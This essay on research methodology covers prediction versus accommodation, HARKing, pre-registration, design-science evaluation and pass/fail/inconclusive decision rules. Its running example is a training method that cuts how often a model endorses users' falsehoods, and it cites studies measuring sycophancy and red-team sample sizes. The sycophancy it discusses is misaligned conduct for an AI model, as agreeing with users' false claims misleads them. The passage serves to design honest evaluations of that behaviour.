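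Mayo argues that researchers can sometimes test a claim on the same data that suggested it. Police may search a DNA database for a match to a crime-scene sample, and name a suspect only because the search found one. If false matches and missed matches are both extremely rare, the match is still strong evidence, because an innocent person would almost certainly not have matched. A dent in her 1976 Camaro first convinced Mayo of this. She could work out what sort of car had hit hers by looking for a tail fin that fitted the dent, since hardly anything else could have left that shape.

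Searching data for a pattern is harmful when the search would probably have found one even if nothing real were there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study, discussed by Leslie Kish in 1959, that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many pairs, some correlations were likely to appear by chance. An investigator who picked out the high correlations afterwards and reported them as discoveries would not have tested them severely.

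### Whether it matters which came first

Philosophers have argued for nearly two centuries over whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it. The second case is called accommodation, and predictivism is the view that prediction provides stronger support. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied in 1843 that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary".

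John Worrall's position falls between these. He asks what the author used the evidence for. When light from a sodium lamp passes through two slits, it forms bright and dark fringes, and a physicist who already accepts that light is a wave can calculate the wavelength from them. The resulting theory fits the fringes only because the physicist used them to set the wavelength. In Worrall's view, the fringes support this version of the theory only if something else supports the wave theory. Similarly, an author might use a hundred conversations to decide how strongly to train the model. The scores would be good evidence about which setting is best if the method works, but much weaker evidence that it works.

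In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall argues that whether evidence came before or after a theory does not in itself affect how strongly it confirms the theory. For example, astronomers had long known that planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. This follows naturally from Copernicus's idea that the Earth orbits the Sun and overtakes other planets, so it fully supports that idea even though it was already known. Defenders of an Earth-centred system had to add extra circles to each planet's path to produce the same effect.

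Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, locate the danger in overfitting, which means matching accidental features of the data that will not recur. All measurements contain some error, so a theory that fits them perfectly has probably fitted the errors too. They rely on a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

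log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. A more flexible model fits the existing data better, which raises the first term, but it also incurs a larger penalty. Exceptions added after a test work much like extra parameters. An author who sees ten failures and writes ten exceptions can match the results exactly without learning anything about the next hundred conversations.

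Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on the first part of it and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie sees all of it before building hers. If other people can inspect both theories and compute their scores, it makes no further difference that Penny predicted data Annie had already seen. If they can't, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. Readers of a paper on a new method usually can't make these checks either, because they see the final version but not how the author arrived at it.

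The psychologist Norbert Kerr named a related practice HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A researcher finds a pattern and writes the paper as though the hypothesis came first. Bell and Kampman quote Kerr's statement that this "translates Type 1 errors into theory", where Type 1 errors are false positives. They also cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 54% admitted to HARKing. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) distinguishes HARKing, which changes the hypothesis to fit the results, from fishing, which changes the experiment until the results support the hypothesis. One of the two speakers in the paper's dialogue defends occasional HARKing. In his example, Ann and Bob both expect a certain technique to be best, but another one wins. Ann reports the surprise as if she had predicted it,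 while Bob hunts for datasets on which his favourite wins. The speaker argues that Ann's readers at least learn which technique won. The other speaker answers that Ann could have labelled her work exploratory.

### The case that only the claim and the data count

Critics of predictivism find it odd that evidence should depend on what the author was thinking. Colin Howson gives an example in which accommodation does no harm. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, finds that a certain share are black, and proposes that about the same share of all the tickets are black. The hypothesis came from the data, and the data still support it very well.

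Howson is right about this kind of claim. If the trained model endorses 12 falsehoods in 100 randomly chosen conversations, the claim that the rate is around 12% is well supported, whether or not anyone predicted it. But the author cannot look at the 12% and then say that anything under 15% had always counted as success.

Some statisticians go further and accept the likelihood principle, which implies that the data bear on a claim only through how probable the claim and its rivals make those data. Under this principle, if an author keeps adding conversations until the score looks good, those conversations provide the same evidence as if the author had planned that number from the start. Error Statistics objects that stopping this way raises the chance of a false conclusion. Richard Royall, who defends a likelihood approach, agrees that such chances matter when planning a study but denies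 that they matter when interpreting its results.

This disagreement matters less for readers of published work, because the likelihood principle applies to all the data, and authors who choose their criteria after seeing the results often leave some of the data out. If a paper omits nineteen failed comparisons, a reader who follows the principle is still reasoning from incomplete evidence.

Rubin brings a different argument against pre-registration, using Popper's own definition of severity. Popper measured it as

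P(*e* | *h*, *b*) / P(*e* | *b*)

where *e* is the evidence, *h* the hypothesis and *b* the background knowledge. A test is severe if the hypothesis makes the result much more probable than it would otherwise be. Nothing in the formula refers to how the researcher found *e* or thought of *h*, so a dated plan cannot help anyone to calculate it. Popper expected individual scientists to be biased and relied on their colleagues to criticise them. Rubin concludes that pre-registration may help readers judge severity in Mayo's sense, but not in Popper's.

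Rubin applies the same reasoning to error rates. If a researcher runs three tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^3, or 14%. Mayo concludes that a researcher who reports only the successful test has misled readers. Rubin replies that the error rate is still 5% if the conclusion concerns only the hypothesis in that test, because the other two tests have no logical bearing on it.

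That is correct for the single hypothesis, but readers heard about this hypothesis because its test succeeded. If the author tries the method on arithmetic, history and medicine, and publishes whichever result comes out well, a useless method has a 14% chance of being published. Colleagues could correct for this only if they knew about the other two topics, and a dated plan is one way for them to find out.

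Rubin's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that pre-registration may not let readers judge a procedure's severity. Most defenders of pre-registration let researchers depart from the plan when the data make this sensible. If nobody can say in advance how many such deviations there might be, nobody can calculate the procedure's error rate. This is a good reason to specify in advance which changes the author may make and when.

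In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the match between the statistical model and the underlying theory, and that pre-registration does nothing to improve that match. In an earlier version, titled "Preregistration is redundant, at best", they ask why anyone should think better of a random guess because the guesser had registered it. They also see nothing wrong with an explanation that comes after the results, provided that researchers test it as rigorously as any other.

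Bayesian Spectacles' *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, written by a colleague of several of the critics, goes through their argument sentence by sentence and agrees with them on ten points. The colleague accepts, for example, that pre-registration does not make up for a weak theory, and that a perfectly rational robot with perfectly unbiased data would not need it. But human researchers favour their own hypotheses without noticing. A strong enough theory might prevent this by specifying exactly which comparisons to make. The colleague doubts that psychology has any theory like that, and notes that astrophysicists, whose theories are much stronger, still hide parts of their data from themselves during analysis. The study of false agreement has no such theory either, since no theory of why models agree with users settles whether "you may well be right, though most sources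 disagree" counts as agreement.

Daniël Lakens, whose defence of pre-registration Rubin criticises, asked researchers to define the practice clearly and tie it to a philosophy of science (Lakens, 2019). His own answer was that pre-registration lets other people judge how severe a test was. In a set of slides, Lakens (2025) concedes that registering a study makes it neither better nor worse, so long as the researchers are perfectly honest, but readers can't tell whether they were. Lakens's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. In 2010, researchers pooled 198 tests and reported a medium-to-large effect. Bell and Kampman now list the idea that willpower is a finite resource among psychology's debunked findings.

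### The date as evidence of selection

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Most critics deny only that prediction has special power of its own. They can accept that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as that the theory does not overfit. Roger White, a participant in the debate, calls this weaker view "not controversial".

In Patrick Maher's thought experiment, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down 100 results before any toss, including heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's prediction far more, because getting 99 tosses right by luck is so unlikely that this person almost certainly has a reliable way of predicting them. In Marc Lange's version, the tosses strictly alternate between heads and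 tails, and both predictions seem equally good because anyone can see the pattern. Successful advance predictions are evidence that their source is reliable, but they add little if an observer can already see that it is.

A date on a success criterion is evidence that the author did not choose the claim to suit the data, or the test to suit the method. Other evidence, such as a complete log of every trial run, could establish the same thing. The date can also mislead. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates examining wounded soldiers, noticing which of his two hypotheses fits them, and registering only that one before carrying out the "real" study. They also discuss researchers who see their results and then find a matching hypothesis in the old literature. That hypothesis is older than the data, but the researchers still chose it to fit.

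Committing in advance has a drawback. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that people are less likely to have manipulated or invented data to support a hypothesis if the data came first. An author who has publicly promised a rate below 5% has a reason to want the raters to find one, so the raters should not know which replies came from the trained model.

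## What design-science research says about objectives and evaluation

Popper and his critics mostly argued about theories that explain the world. Researchers who build things have their own literature on method, called design science. They design an artefact to solve a problem, then evaluate it to learn something others can use. Much of this literature comes from information systems, the academic field that studies how organisations use computing.

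The basic idea goes back to Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). Pries-Heje, Baskerville and Venable (2008), in *Strategies for Design Science Research Evaluation*, find three parts in Simon's account: a logic for prescribing what to do, a search for alternatives, and the evaluation of the design. Simon largely left evaluation for others to work out.

Ordinary design doesn't have to produce new knowledge. Peffers and colleagues give the example of a curved wooden staircase, which a designer may build from a simple sketch and a few measurements. Venable and colleagues argue that an evaluation in research has to judge both how useful the artefact is and how good the resulting knowledge is. A researcher who publishes the method against false agreement therefore has to give other people a reason to think it will work on their models too.

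### Requirements and testable propositions

Walls, Widmeyer and El Sawy (1992) wanted design research to produce theories about how to build a particular kind of system, whose objectives they called meta-requirements. As Pries-Heje and colleagues describe the proposal, researchers should state testable hypotheses about whether the product achieves the meta-requirements, and separate ones about whether the design process does. For the method against false agreement, a hypothesis about the product might be that the trained model endorses less than 5% of users' falsehoods. A hypothesis about the process might be that another team following the published recipe will produce a model that does the same. Walls and colleagues gave no guidance on how to test either kind of hypothesis.

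Gregor and Jones (2007) also include testable propositions in their account of a design theory. Larsen, Lukyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *Validity in Design Science*, quote them as saying that researchers test these propositions "through an instantiation" (building a system or applying a method) or, in rare cases, by deduction. Researchers can therefore state the propositions before the artefact exists, but they usually need the artefact to test them.

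But an author can also write a testable proposition after seeing the results, to fit what the artefact turned out to do. March and Smith (1995) constrain the timing even less. They divide design science into building and evaluating, and in the summary by Pries-Heje and colleagues, developing the criteria is part of evaluating. A researcher could follow that division and still choose the criteria after building the artefact.

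Hevner and colleagues (2004) set out seven guidelines for design science, one of which is to rigorously demonstrate an artefact's "utility, quality, and efficacy". They list five families of evaluation method (observational, analytical, experimental, testing and descriptive) and attributes that a researcher might evaluate, such as accuracy, reliability, usability and fit with the organisation. Pries-Heje and colleagues complain that Hevner and colleagues offer little guidance on choosing among the methods. The choice of attributes matters at least as much as the choice of method, because an artefact that does poorly on accuracy may still do well on usability.

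Hevner and colleagues suggest where criteria might come from. Venable and colleagues borrow their term "relevance cycle" for judging an artefact by what it contributes to the setting where people use it. If a researcher takes the criteria from the needs of that setting, those needs will usually predate the design, but somebody still has to write them down before the design starts to influence what counts as a need.

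### Six activities, and what happens if the second comes last

Peffers and colleagues built their methodology by comparing seven earlier accounts of design research. They found substantial agreement, but not much about objectives. They name only two of the seven as explicitly turning the problem into objectives or requirements. In the others they found this step only by implication, for example in the demand by Hevner and colleagues that the problem be relevant. They made it an activity in its own right. Applied to the method against false agreement, their six activities go as follows:

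1. **Identify the problem and motivate the work.** The researcher defines the problem and explains why a solution would be valuable. Peffers and colleagues suggest breaking the problem into parts, so the researcher might separate agreeing with a user's opinion, accepting a flawed premise and confirming a wrong calculation.
2. **Define the objectives of a solution.** The researcher infers them from the problem and from what is possible and feasible. Knowing how often current models endorse falsehoods, and how far existing training reduces this, the researcher might aim for less than 5% on each part of the problem.
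3. **Design and develop the artefact.** The researcher decides what the training should do and how its pieces fit together, then writes the code and trains a model.
4. **Demonstrate it.** The researcher uses the artefact on at least one instance of the problem, in an experiment, a simulation, a case study or some other suitable way.
5. **Evaluate it.** The researcher compares the objectives with the results observed in the demonstration, and decides whether to go back and improve the design or to move on.
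6. **Communicate the work** to other researchers and, where appropriate, to practitioners.

The evaluation in activity 5 uses results from the demonstration in activity 4. If the researcher demonstrated the method on ten easy conversations, the evaluation uses the same ten. Peffers and colleagues mention many possible forms of evaluation, including satisfaction surveys, client feedback and measures of response time, but do not ask for separate test cases.

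They do ask for a comparison, and the comparison needs an objective that did not come from the results. Suppose training cuts the rate at which the model endorses users' opinions from 40% to 4%, but the model still accepts 30% of flawed premises. A researcher who had aimed for less than 5% on each would find one success and one failure, and would return to activity 3 with a specific problem to fix. A researcher who writes the objective last can say that the aim was to resist users' opinions. The comparison then shows complete success, as it would have for any results, because the researcher chose the objective to match them. The 30% no longer counts as a shortfall, so readers aren't warned about flawed premises and the researcher has less reason to improve the method.

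A researcher might fit the objectives to the finished method without meaning to. Peffers and colleagues accept that objectives don't have to cover the whole problem, because design usually produces partial and incremental solutions. They also let feasibility influence the objectives. Before the design exists, a researcher judges feasibility from other people's methods. Afterwards, the researcher also draws on their own results, and whatever the new method failed to do will tend to look infeasible.

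### Judging a design before building it

Most accounts of design science put evaluation after construction. Pries-Heje and colleagues propose also evaluating the design before anyone builds it. They adapt the idea from the way organisations evaluate computer systems before buying them.

The training method in the running example teaches a model to answer as it would if the user had expressed no opinion. Before training anything, the researcher could collect the falsehoods in an assistant's logs, put each to the untrained model as a neutral question, and measure the share it endorses. If that share is 12%, even perfect training would leave a rate of about 12%, unless it also improved the model's knowledge. The design would then probably miss an objective of 5%, which the researcher can tell only because they had already set that objective. Having learned this with little work, they could change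 the design or restrict the claim to falsehoods that the model recognises when asked neutrally.

Zhao and colleagues (2000) proposed new ways to distribute information inside organisations in place of ordinary mailing lists. Instead of building the system, they worked through a seminar announcement they had invented. Pries-Heje and colleagues summarise the measure used as "it is possible". The example shows that the idea is coherent enough to apply to one simple case. With an objective such as halving the number of irrelevant messages, the early evaluation could have ruled the design out.

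Sonnenberg and vom Brocke (2012), in *Evaluations in the Science of the Artificial*, give two reasons for not leaving evaluation until the end. The practical one is that researchers spend much of a project building, and decisions made during design affect an artefact's usefulness more than anything done once it is running. Researchers who evaluate only the finished artefact may have spent years on an insignificant solution.

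Their other reason is philosophical. Juhani Iivari, another design-science theorist, had argued that a recommendation such as "to reduce false agreement, train on pairs of prompts like these" is neither true nor false, and that only descriptions can be true, such as an observation that people found the artefact useful. Sonnenberg and vom Brocke object that researchers would then have no valid knowledge to build on until the project was over, and that other people could not justify reusing parts of the design. They think a recommendation can acquire a "truth-like value" if researchers justify and document the decisions behind it during the project. So they ask researchers to evaluate the design decisions as well as the artefact's usefulness, to write the design up as a theory with a purpose and testable propositions, and to hold several rounds of evaluation before and after construction.

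A good justification is weaker evidence than a test, because the researcher might have sound reasons for every choice in the training method and still produce a model that agrees with everybody. Sonnenberg and vom Brocke also suggest presenting the problem, the objectives and an early blueprint to other researchers while the work is under way, to build agreement that the problem matters. Colleagues would then have heard the objectives before the results existed, which would make it harder to replace the objectives unnoticed.

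### Planning an evaluation with FEDS

Venable and colleagues wrote FEDS because earlier texts told researchers to evaluate their artefacts without explaining how to choose an evaluation. In the first of its four steps, researchers set out the goals of the evaluation. These include rigour, reducing risk, protecting people from harm, and saving time and money, and they may compete. In FEDS, rigour covers showing both that the artefact caused the result (efficacy) and that it works in real situations (effectiveness).

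Researchers then choose a strategy to suit those goals. If the main danger is that people will not use the artefact as intended, FEDS recommends moving quickly to trials with real users. If the main danger is technical, or trials with real users would cost too much, it recommends starting with laboratory tests. Small and simple projects may go almost straight to a final trial, and purely technical artefacts may never need a trial with users. For the method against false agreement, the researcher might begin with scripted conversations and move on to real ones, because people's reactions to contradiction are hard to script.

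In the third step, researchers decide which properties to evaluate. In the fourth, they plan each round of evaluation, working out who will do what and when, given the available resources.

None of the four steps requires researchers to set a threshold. Venable and colleagues add that the order of the steps "may easily shift and iterate depending on the situation". They reason, sensibly, that researchers may have to think about the properties early because the properties can affect the choice of strategy. But researchers can also use this freedom to reconsider the properties after seeing which of them the artefact has.

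Venable and colleagues do warn about false positives, or concluding that an artefact works when it does not. Their discussion of one example shows how easily an evaluation can risk this. Albert and colleagues (2004) proposed GIST (Gather-Infer-Segment-Track), a model for designing and managing websites, and applied it to the site of one of the fifty largest companies in the United States. They reported a tremendous improvement and said that the company considered its investment and the use of GIST "a huge success". Venable and colleagues note that this verdict came from unspecified informants. They add that Albert and colleagues did not name the company's previous method and gave no evidence about how easy GIST was to learn or how long it took to apply. They still conclude that Albert and colleagues could make a strong, rigorous statement about GIST's usefulness, because they had put it to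 a real test.

A trial at a real company resembles the intended use more than an invented example does, but a real setting is not enough, because the trial also has to be a severe test. People who have just paid for a new website will often be pleased with it, whether or not the designers' particular method contributed anything. Albert and colleagues had said they would check whether the redesign helped the company identify business leads. If they had set a required increase in leads beforehand, the redesign would have been much more likely to miss that target than to receive an unfavourable opinion.

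Venable and colleagues tested FEDS on a doctoral project by Kristiansen, at the university where Pries-Heje is a professor. Kristiansen used an early version of FEDS to plan the evaluation of his method for designing outdoor games tied to a particular place. In one round, he sketched 26 games with the method in three sessions and learned how to improve it. Later he redesigned a game about the chalk cliffs on the Danish island of Møn and had students try the method in a workshop. The main criterion in the early rounds was whether the method produced several good designs, but in the last round it was whether a game lived up to expectations and was aesthetically pleasing.

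Researchers may have good reasons to change criteria between rounds, because they expect different things from a draft than from a finished product. But it is hard to show that a product has not "lived up to expectations" unless somebody recorded the expectations. Venable and colleagues treat the completed project as evidence that FEDS is useful, but this is weak support because a doctoral student might well have finished without FEDS. They acknowledge that they have evaluated it on only a small number of studies.

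### Matching the evidence to the claim

Fixing an objective early is of little use if the author then tests one thing and claims another. Larsen and colleagues found that most design-science researchers do not say what kind of validity their evaluations are meant to establish. Larsen and colleagues also sort claims about artefacts into three types, each of which needs a different comparison.

| Type of claim | Example for the method against false agreement | Comparison it needs |
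|---|---|---|
| Criterion claim: the artefact is useful | The trained model endorses fewer falsehoods than models trained with the best existing method | Both methods on the same conversations |
| Causal claim: a particular part produces the benefit | The fall comes from pairing each opinionated prompt with a neutral one | The same training without the pairing |
| Context claim: the benefit holds in a stated setting | The fall also occurs when ordinary users talk to the assistant | Conversations with real users, then with users of other products |

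Larsen and colleagues found a criterion claim in every design-science paper in their survey, a causal claim in half of them, and a context claim in only 14%. Some authors may have had evidence for a context claim they didn't make, but readers of the papers without one had to guess where the artefact would work. Lukyanenko and colleagues (2019) did better when they proposed a way of collecting data from volunteers. They claimed that the method suits open-ended tasks in large citizen-science projects but should not help when paid online workers answer closed questions. Other researchers can test both parts of this scope limit.

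Larsen and colleagues come closer than most of the earlier texts to recommending a dated commitment. They say that validity is strongest when researchers register predictions before the results exist, but they do not require this of everybody. They also accept the more common practice of testing against existing data that researchers have kept from the artefact, and weaker comparisons where these are enough for the claim. When they classified 79 evaluations from a random sample of 32 papers, they put only three in the predictive category.

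Larsen and colleagues' evaluation of their own framework gives a small example of why the analysis should also be fixed in advance. Eleven design scientists applied the framework to their own projects and gave its usefulness an average rating of 5.64 on a seven-point scale. One survey item, which reflected a worry that the framework would slow research down, scored lower than the rest, and without it the average rises to 6.14. Larsen and colleagues report both figures, so readers can see how much that item changes the average.

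A long project may produce several artefacts, each with its own claims. Tuunanen and colleagues (2024) divide such projects into stages called echelons. Larsen and colleagues describe these stages as producing different artefacts that researchers can evaluate one at a time. For example, a project on false agreement might first produce a measure of it, then a training method, then an assistant for customers. The researcher could check the measure against human judgement before designing the training method. If the method later scored badly, it would be harder to blame the measure.

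### Whether design science requires the order

The main design-science texts say that researchers should state objectives and evaluate artefacts against them. They do not support the stronger claim, made by some people, that design science requires researchers to fix their criteria before they design anything.

Peffers and colleagues put objectives before design, but call the order "nominally sequential" and say that researchers may start at almost any step. A project can begin with a problem, with a need in industry that suggests an objective, or with an existing artefact, perhaps one made for a different purpose. It can also begin with a practical solution that worked, for instance in a consulting job, after which the researchers "work backward to apply rigor to the process retroactively". Because the success comes first in that last case, any objective the researchers write afterwards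 will fit it. Peffers and colleagues expect other good methodologies to appear, and ask readers not to treat theirs as "a rigid orthodoxy" for criticising work that departs from it.

Peffers and colleagues also evaluated their methodology leniently. One of its objectives was consistency with earlier work on design science. Since they had assembled the methodology from that work, they call the consistency "an inherent outcome of the process", so the methodology could not have failed to meet this objective. For the other objectives, they took four published research projects and redescribed them in terms of the six activities. The team chose these projects partly because each illustrated a different starting point, and its members had worked on three of the four. They conclude that in each case "the process worked well", although the process did not exist when the projects were carried out.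 The exercise shows that the six activities can describe a range of past projects, but not that following them makes new projects better. They name direct use in new research as the next step.

In the August 2026 guide to cybersecurity methods, Le argues that most design science in security is weakest at activity 2, because researchers state their objectives qualitatively "and the evaluation then cannot fail". One of the four projects discussed above fits this description well. It developed a planning method for Digia, a Finnish software firm, and its first objective was to use ideas from many people in and around the organisation. The method consisted largely of interviewing 32 such people and turning their answers into proposals at a workshop, so anyone who carried it out would have met the objective.

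Another project built software for voice and video calls over the internet. The team did not want it to overwhelm an ordinary desktop computer, and measured processor use, delays and the time needed to set up a call. Peffers and colleagues report that all the results were satisfactory, but do not say what figures would have been unsatisfactory. A third project set out to make analyses of community health data cost-effective by automating data collection. The evaluation Peffers and colleagues describe covers accuracy and flexibility, but not cost.

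The remaining research project had a test it could have failed. Two researchers devised a measure of how much of a company's software came from reused code. They applied it to five software projects and got rates between 50.5% and 76.0%. They then asked the developers to assess how much code each project had reused, without telling them the measured rates. The developers' relative assessments agreed with the measure; if they hadn't, the researchers would have had to explain why.

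Le's complaint is about vagueness, and an objective can be definite without containing a number. The team that built the calling software also required it to get through firewalls without anyone having to change them. That objective is qualitative, but a single blocked call could show that the software had not met it. "The model should be more honest with users" doesn't specify any result that would show failure, and adding a score out of ten would not fix that.

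Le presents the same six activities as Peffers and colleagues, but makes them stricter. Peffers and colleagues allow objectives to be quantitative or qualitative. Le requires them to be measurable, includes "measurable objectives fixed before build" in a checklist, and lists objectives written after the artefact among the typical failures of design science. Le also says that researchers should write down, before choosing any method, what observation would make them report that their approach did not work, and that a study with no such observation "is not an evaluation". So at least one recent guide asks for objectives in advance, although it covers only one field and goes beyond the methodology it draws on.

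Le's evidence for the stricter rule is suggestive. Le reviewed 151 works and rated how well the evidence supported their findings. The findings with the weakest support came mostly from studies whose evaluation had only one possible outcome. But Le did the rating alone, and someone who favours the stricter rule would naturally give a low rating to a study that could not fail. Le also ranks evaluation designs from weakest to strongest: a constructed example, expert opinion, use in a real organisation, comparison with an existing artefact, and a controlled experiment. Most of the design-science work in the review relied on expert opinion or a single organisation. In one study, ten professionals from three financial institutions helped to improve a decision aid for people who manage security incidents. Its designers were more candid than most, reporting that it might be useful and that they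 had not yet run a final test.

Peffers and colleagues argue against requiring a fixed order. They say that in other kinds of research, people sometimes settle on their research questions after collecting or analysing the data, and "we have all observed that this happens with no ill effects". They want a methodology to reflect how researchers really work. Their description is reasonable, since many useful artefacts began as accidents, but it is poor evidence that the order does not matter. The ill effect to worry about is a false positive, which the people who publish it cannot tell from a success. It comes to light only if somebody tests the claim again on new material, as Buchka and colleagues did when they compared inventors' results with other people's.

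Action design research, which Sein and colleagues proposed in 2011, is a more serious challenge, because it makes evaluation part of building instead of a separate stage. Researchers develop the artefact inside a real organisation and evaluate it there throughout, following a principle that Larsen and colleagues quote as "authentic and concurrent evaluation". Sonnenberg and vom Brocke, drawing on Sein and colleagues, explain that an artefact takes shape gradually during a project, which a sequence of building and then evaluating hardly allows for. Testing the artefact where people will use it also helps with context claims.

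Suppose a company tries the trained model in customer service. After two weeks, staff report that it now contradicts customers who are right about their own orders. The researchers add a new objective, that the model should accept true statements, and train it again. They might never have thought of the new objective in a laboratory, and it would be foolish to reject it because it was not in the original list.

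But someone still has to test the result. Sonnenberg and vom Brocke point out that even in action design research, where the cycles are shorter, each evaluation comes after the researchers have built or revised something. By Le's rule, a round of testing that changes the artefact cannot also test the changed version. If the staff are satisfied after six weeks and the project ends there, the final model has not been tested, and the staff's satisfaction comes from weeks in which the researchers were adjusting the model to suit them.

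Using a design in a new setting can provide part of the missing test. Zaitsev and Mankinen (2022) used action design research to develop an app that teaches people in Cambodia about money, and the app was later used in Nepal. Larsen and colleagues count this as evidence that its benefits extend beyond one setting, though the app needed some adaptation first.

The researchers at the company could also stop changing the model after six weeks, write down the rates of false agreement and of wrongly contradicting customers that they would accept, and then spend two weeks measuring both. They would then have set the criteria before the final test but after designing the model. A good result would show that the finished model does what the company now wants, but it would be much weaker evidence about the idea the researchers started with.

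## Turning an objective into pass, fail and inconclusive

A company that sets 5% as the highest rate of false agreement it will accept still can't tell whether a method has passed. Suppose it tests the trained model in 124 conversations, and the model endorses the user's falsehood in three and returns a blank reply in another five. One colleague passes the method because 3 in 124 is 2.4%. Another counts the blanks as failures, gets 8 in 124, or 6.5%, and fails it. A third thinks 124 conversations are too few to tell. A decision rule lets the company settle how to count blanks and how large the test must be before anyone has a result to defend.

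### What goes into the rule

The author first chooses one primary measure, because a method that can pass on any of several measures has several chances to pass by luck. The measure has to include the question format and the scoring method. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same sycophancy questions as multiple choice, with a program extracting the choice, and as open-ended questions, with another model judging the replies. The models scored 19.6 percentage points better on the open-ended version. Gringras attributes the gap to the measurement, not to any change in how safe the models were.

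The next part is the population, meaning all the cases the claim covers. For a training method, these include models as well as conversations. Gringras also tested models inside a program that splits a task into pieces and gives them to several copies of the model. On the sycophancy questions, this made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Meta's Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. An author who tests on one model should therefore claim success only for that model, and one who averages over several should also report each model's result.

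The author also needs a baseline, since a rate below 5% is no achievement if something simpler gets there. Adding "correct the user's mistakes" to the model's instructions costs almost nothing, so the method should at least beat that. The remaining parts are the threshold, the side effects that would cancel a success, and what to do about runs that go wrong. For the method against false agreement, the whole rule might be:

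1. The measure is the share of replies that endorse the user's false statement, firmly or with a hedge, according to two raters who do not know which model wrote them.
2. The cases are 124 conversations drawn at random from one month of an assistant's logs, at most one per user, in which the user states something false.
3. The trained model must endorse fewer falsehoods than the untrained model does when told to correct users' mistakes.
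4. Its true rate of endorsement must be below 5%.
5. Its accuracy on ordinary questions must not fall by 2 points or more, and the share of users' *true* statements that it accepts must not fall by 5 points or more.
6. If the network fails, the author runs the conversation again. A blank or garbled reply from the model counts as an endorsement.

The method passes overall if it passes on all of items 3, 4 and 5, and fails if it fails on any of them. If success on any one item were enough, a bad method would have extra chances to pass.

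For item 3, both models answer the same conversations, and the comparison counts only those where exactly one model endorses the falsehood. If there are ten of these, the trained model should be the one that doesn't endorse it in at least nine. The threshold is nine because ten tosses of a fair coin give nine or more heads about 1% of the time, but eight or more over 5% of the time.

Item 6 can decide the result. If the model endorses two falsehoods and leaves five of its 124 replies blank, counting the blanks as endorsements gives seven in 124, which is inconclusive by the calculation below. Counting them as good replies gives two in 124, which is a pass. Dropping them gives two in 119, which narrowly misses a pass.

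### Why there are three verdicts

An observed rate is only an estimate of the true one. A confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with the result. To find its upper limit, the author asks how high the true rate could be before a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate below which a result this *bad* would occur less than 5% of the time. Each limit holds at 95% confidence. (Statisticians call the range between them a 90% interval, because it leaves out 5% at each end.)

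The method passes on item 4 if the whole interval lies below 5%, and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval includes 5%, the result is inconclusive. For 124 conversations, the verdicts change at these points:

| Falsehoods endorsed | Observed rate | Interval for the true rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.3% to 4.99% | Pass |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.7% to 6.1% | Inconclusive |
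| 10 | 8.1% | 4.4% to 13.3% | Inconclusive |
| 11 | 8.9% | 5.1% to 14.3% | Fail |

The inconclusive band is wide, and with only two verdicts the author would have to count results in it as either passes or failures. If they counted as failures, the author would report that a method with three endorsements doesn't work, although its observed rate is half the limit. Counting them as passes would let a method that endorsed 8% of falsehoods succeed, and would make smaller tests easier to pass.

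The company still has to decide what to do after an inconclusive result, so it should also state its plan in advance. If the method might harm users, the sensible default is to keep the old system until somebody runs a larger test.

### How many cases, and how many failures to allow

The smallest test that can establish a failure rate below 5% allows no failures. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the chance that all *n* conversations are clean is 0.95^*n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59. A clean run of 59 conversations therefore gives a severity of 0.95.

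An author who allows one failure has to count a second way of passing:

0.95^*n* + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 93. Allowing two failures adds a third term and raises the number to 124. Under all three rules, a method with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing, but a good method's chance of passing differs greatly from rule to rule.

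| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | If it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 17% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 23% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 28% |

Under the zero-failure rule, an author whose method fails in 1% of conversations has only slightly better than an even chance of passing. The rule that uses 65 more conversations raises that chance to 87%. A method with a true failure rate of 3% (last column) also meets the objective, but it would usually miss a pass under any of these rules, and the author would need about 600 conversations for an 80% chance of passing. An author who calculates this before testing can find the money for a larger test or choose a claim that a small test can support.

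The calculation is much less useful once results are in. Suppose an author plans to run 59 conversations, sees one failure, and continues to 93 because one failure is allowed there. A second failure turns up, so the author continues to 124. Each rule in the table is valid by itself, but an author who moves from one to the next will pass a method with a true failure rate of 5% about 9% of the time. An author can plan several stopping points, provided they are fixed beforehand and a stronger result is required at each.

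The number of cases a clean test needs is roughly three divided by the threshold, so it grows quickly as the threshold falls. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 cases for a harm rate of 1%, fewer than the 520 in a widely used set of harmful prompts. For a rate of 0.1%, the same arithmetic gives 2,995. Kaur also considers harms so rare that clean results stop being informative. If the feared rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 trials, even 100,000 clean trials can't double the odds that the true rate is half the feared one. Testing for harms that rare requires some other kind of evidence.

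All of this assumes roughly independent cases, which 59 rewordings of one user's mistake would not be.

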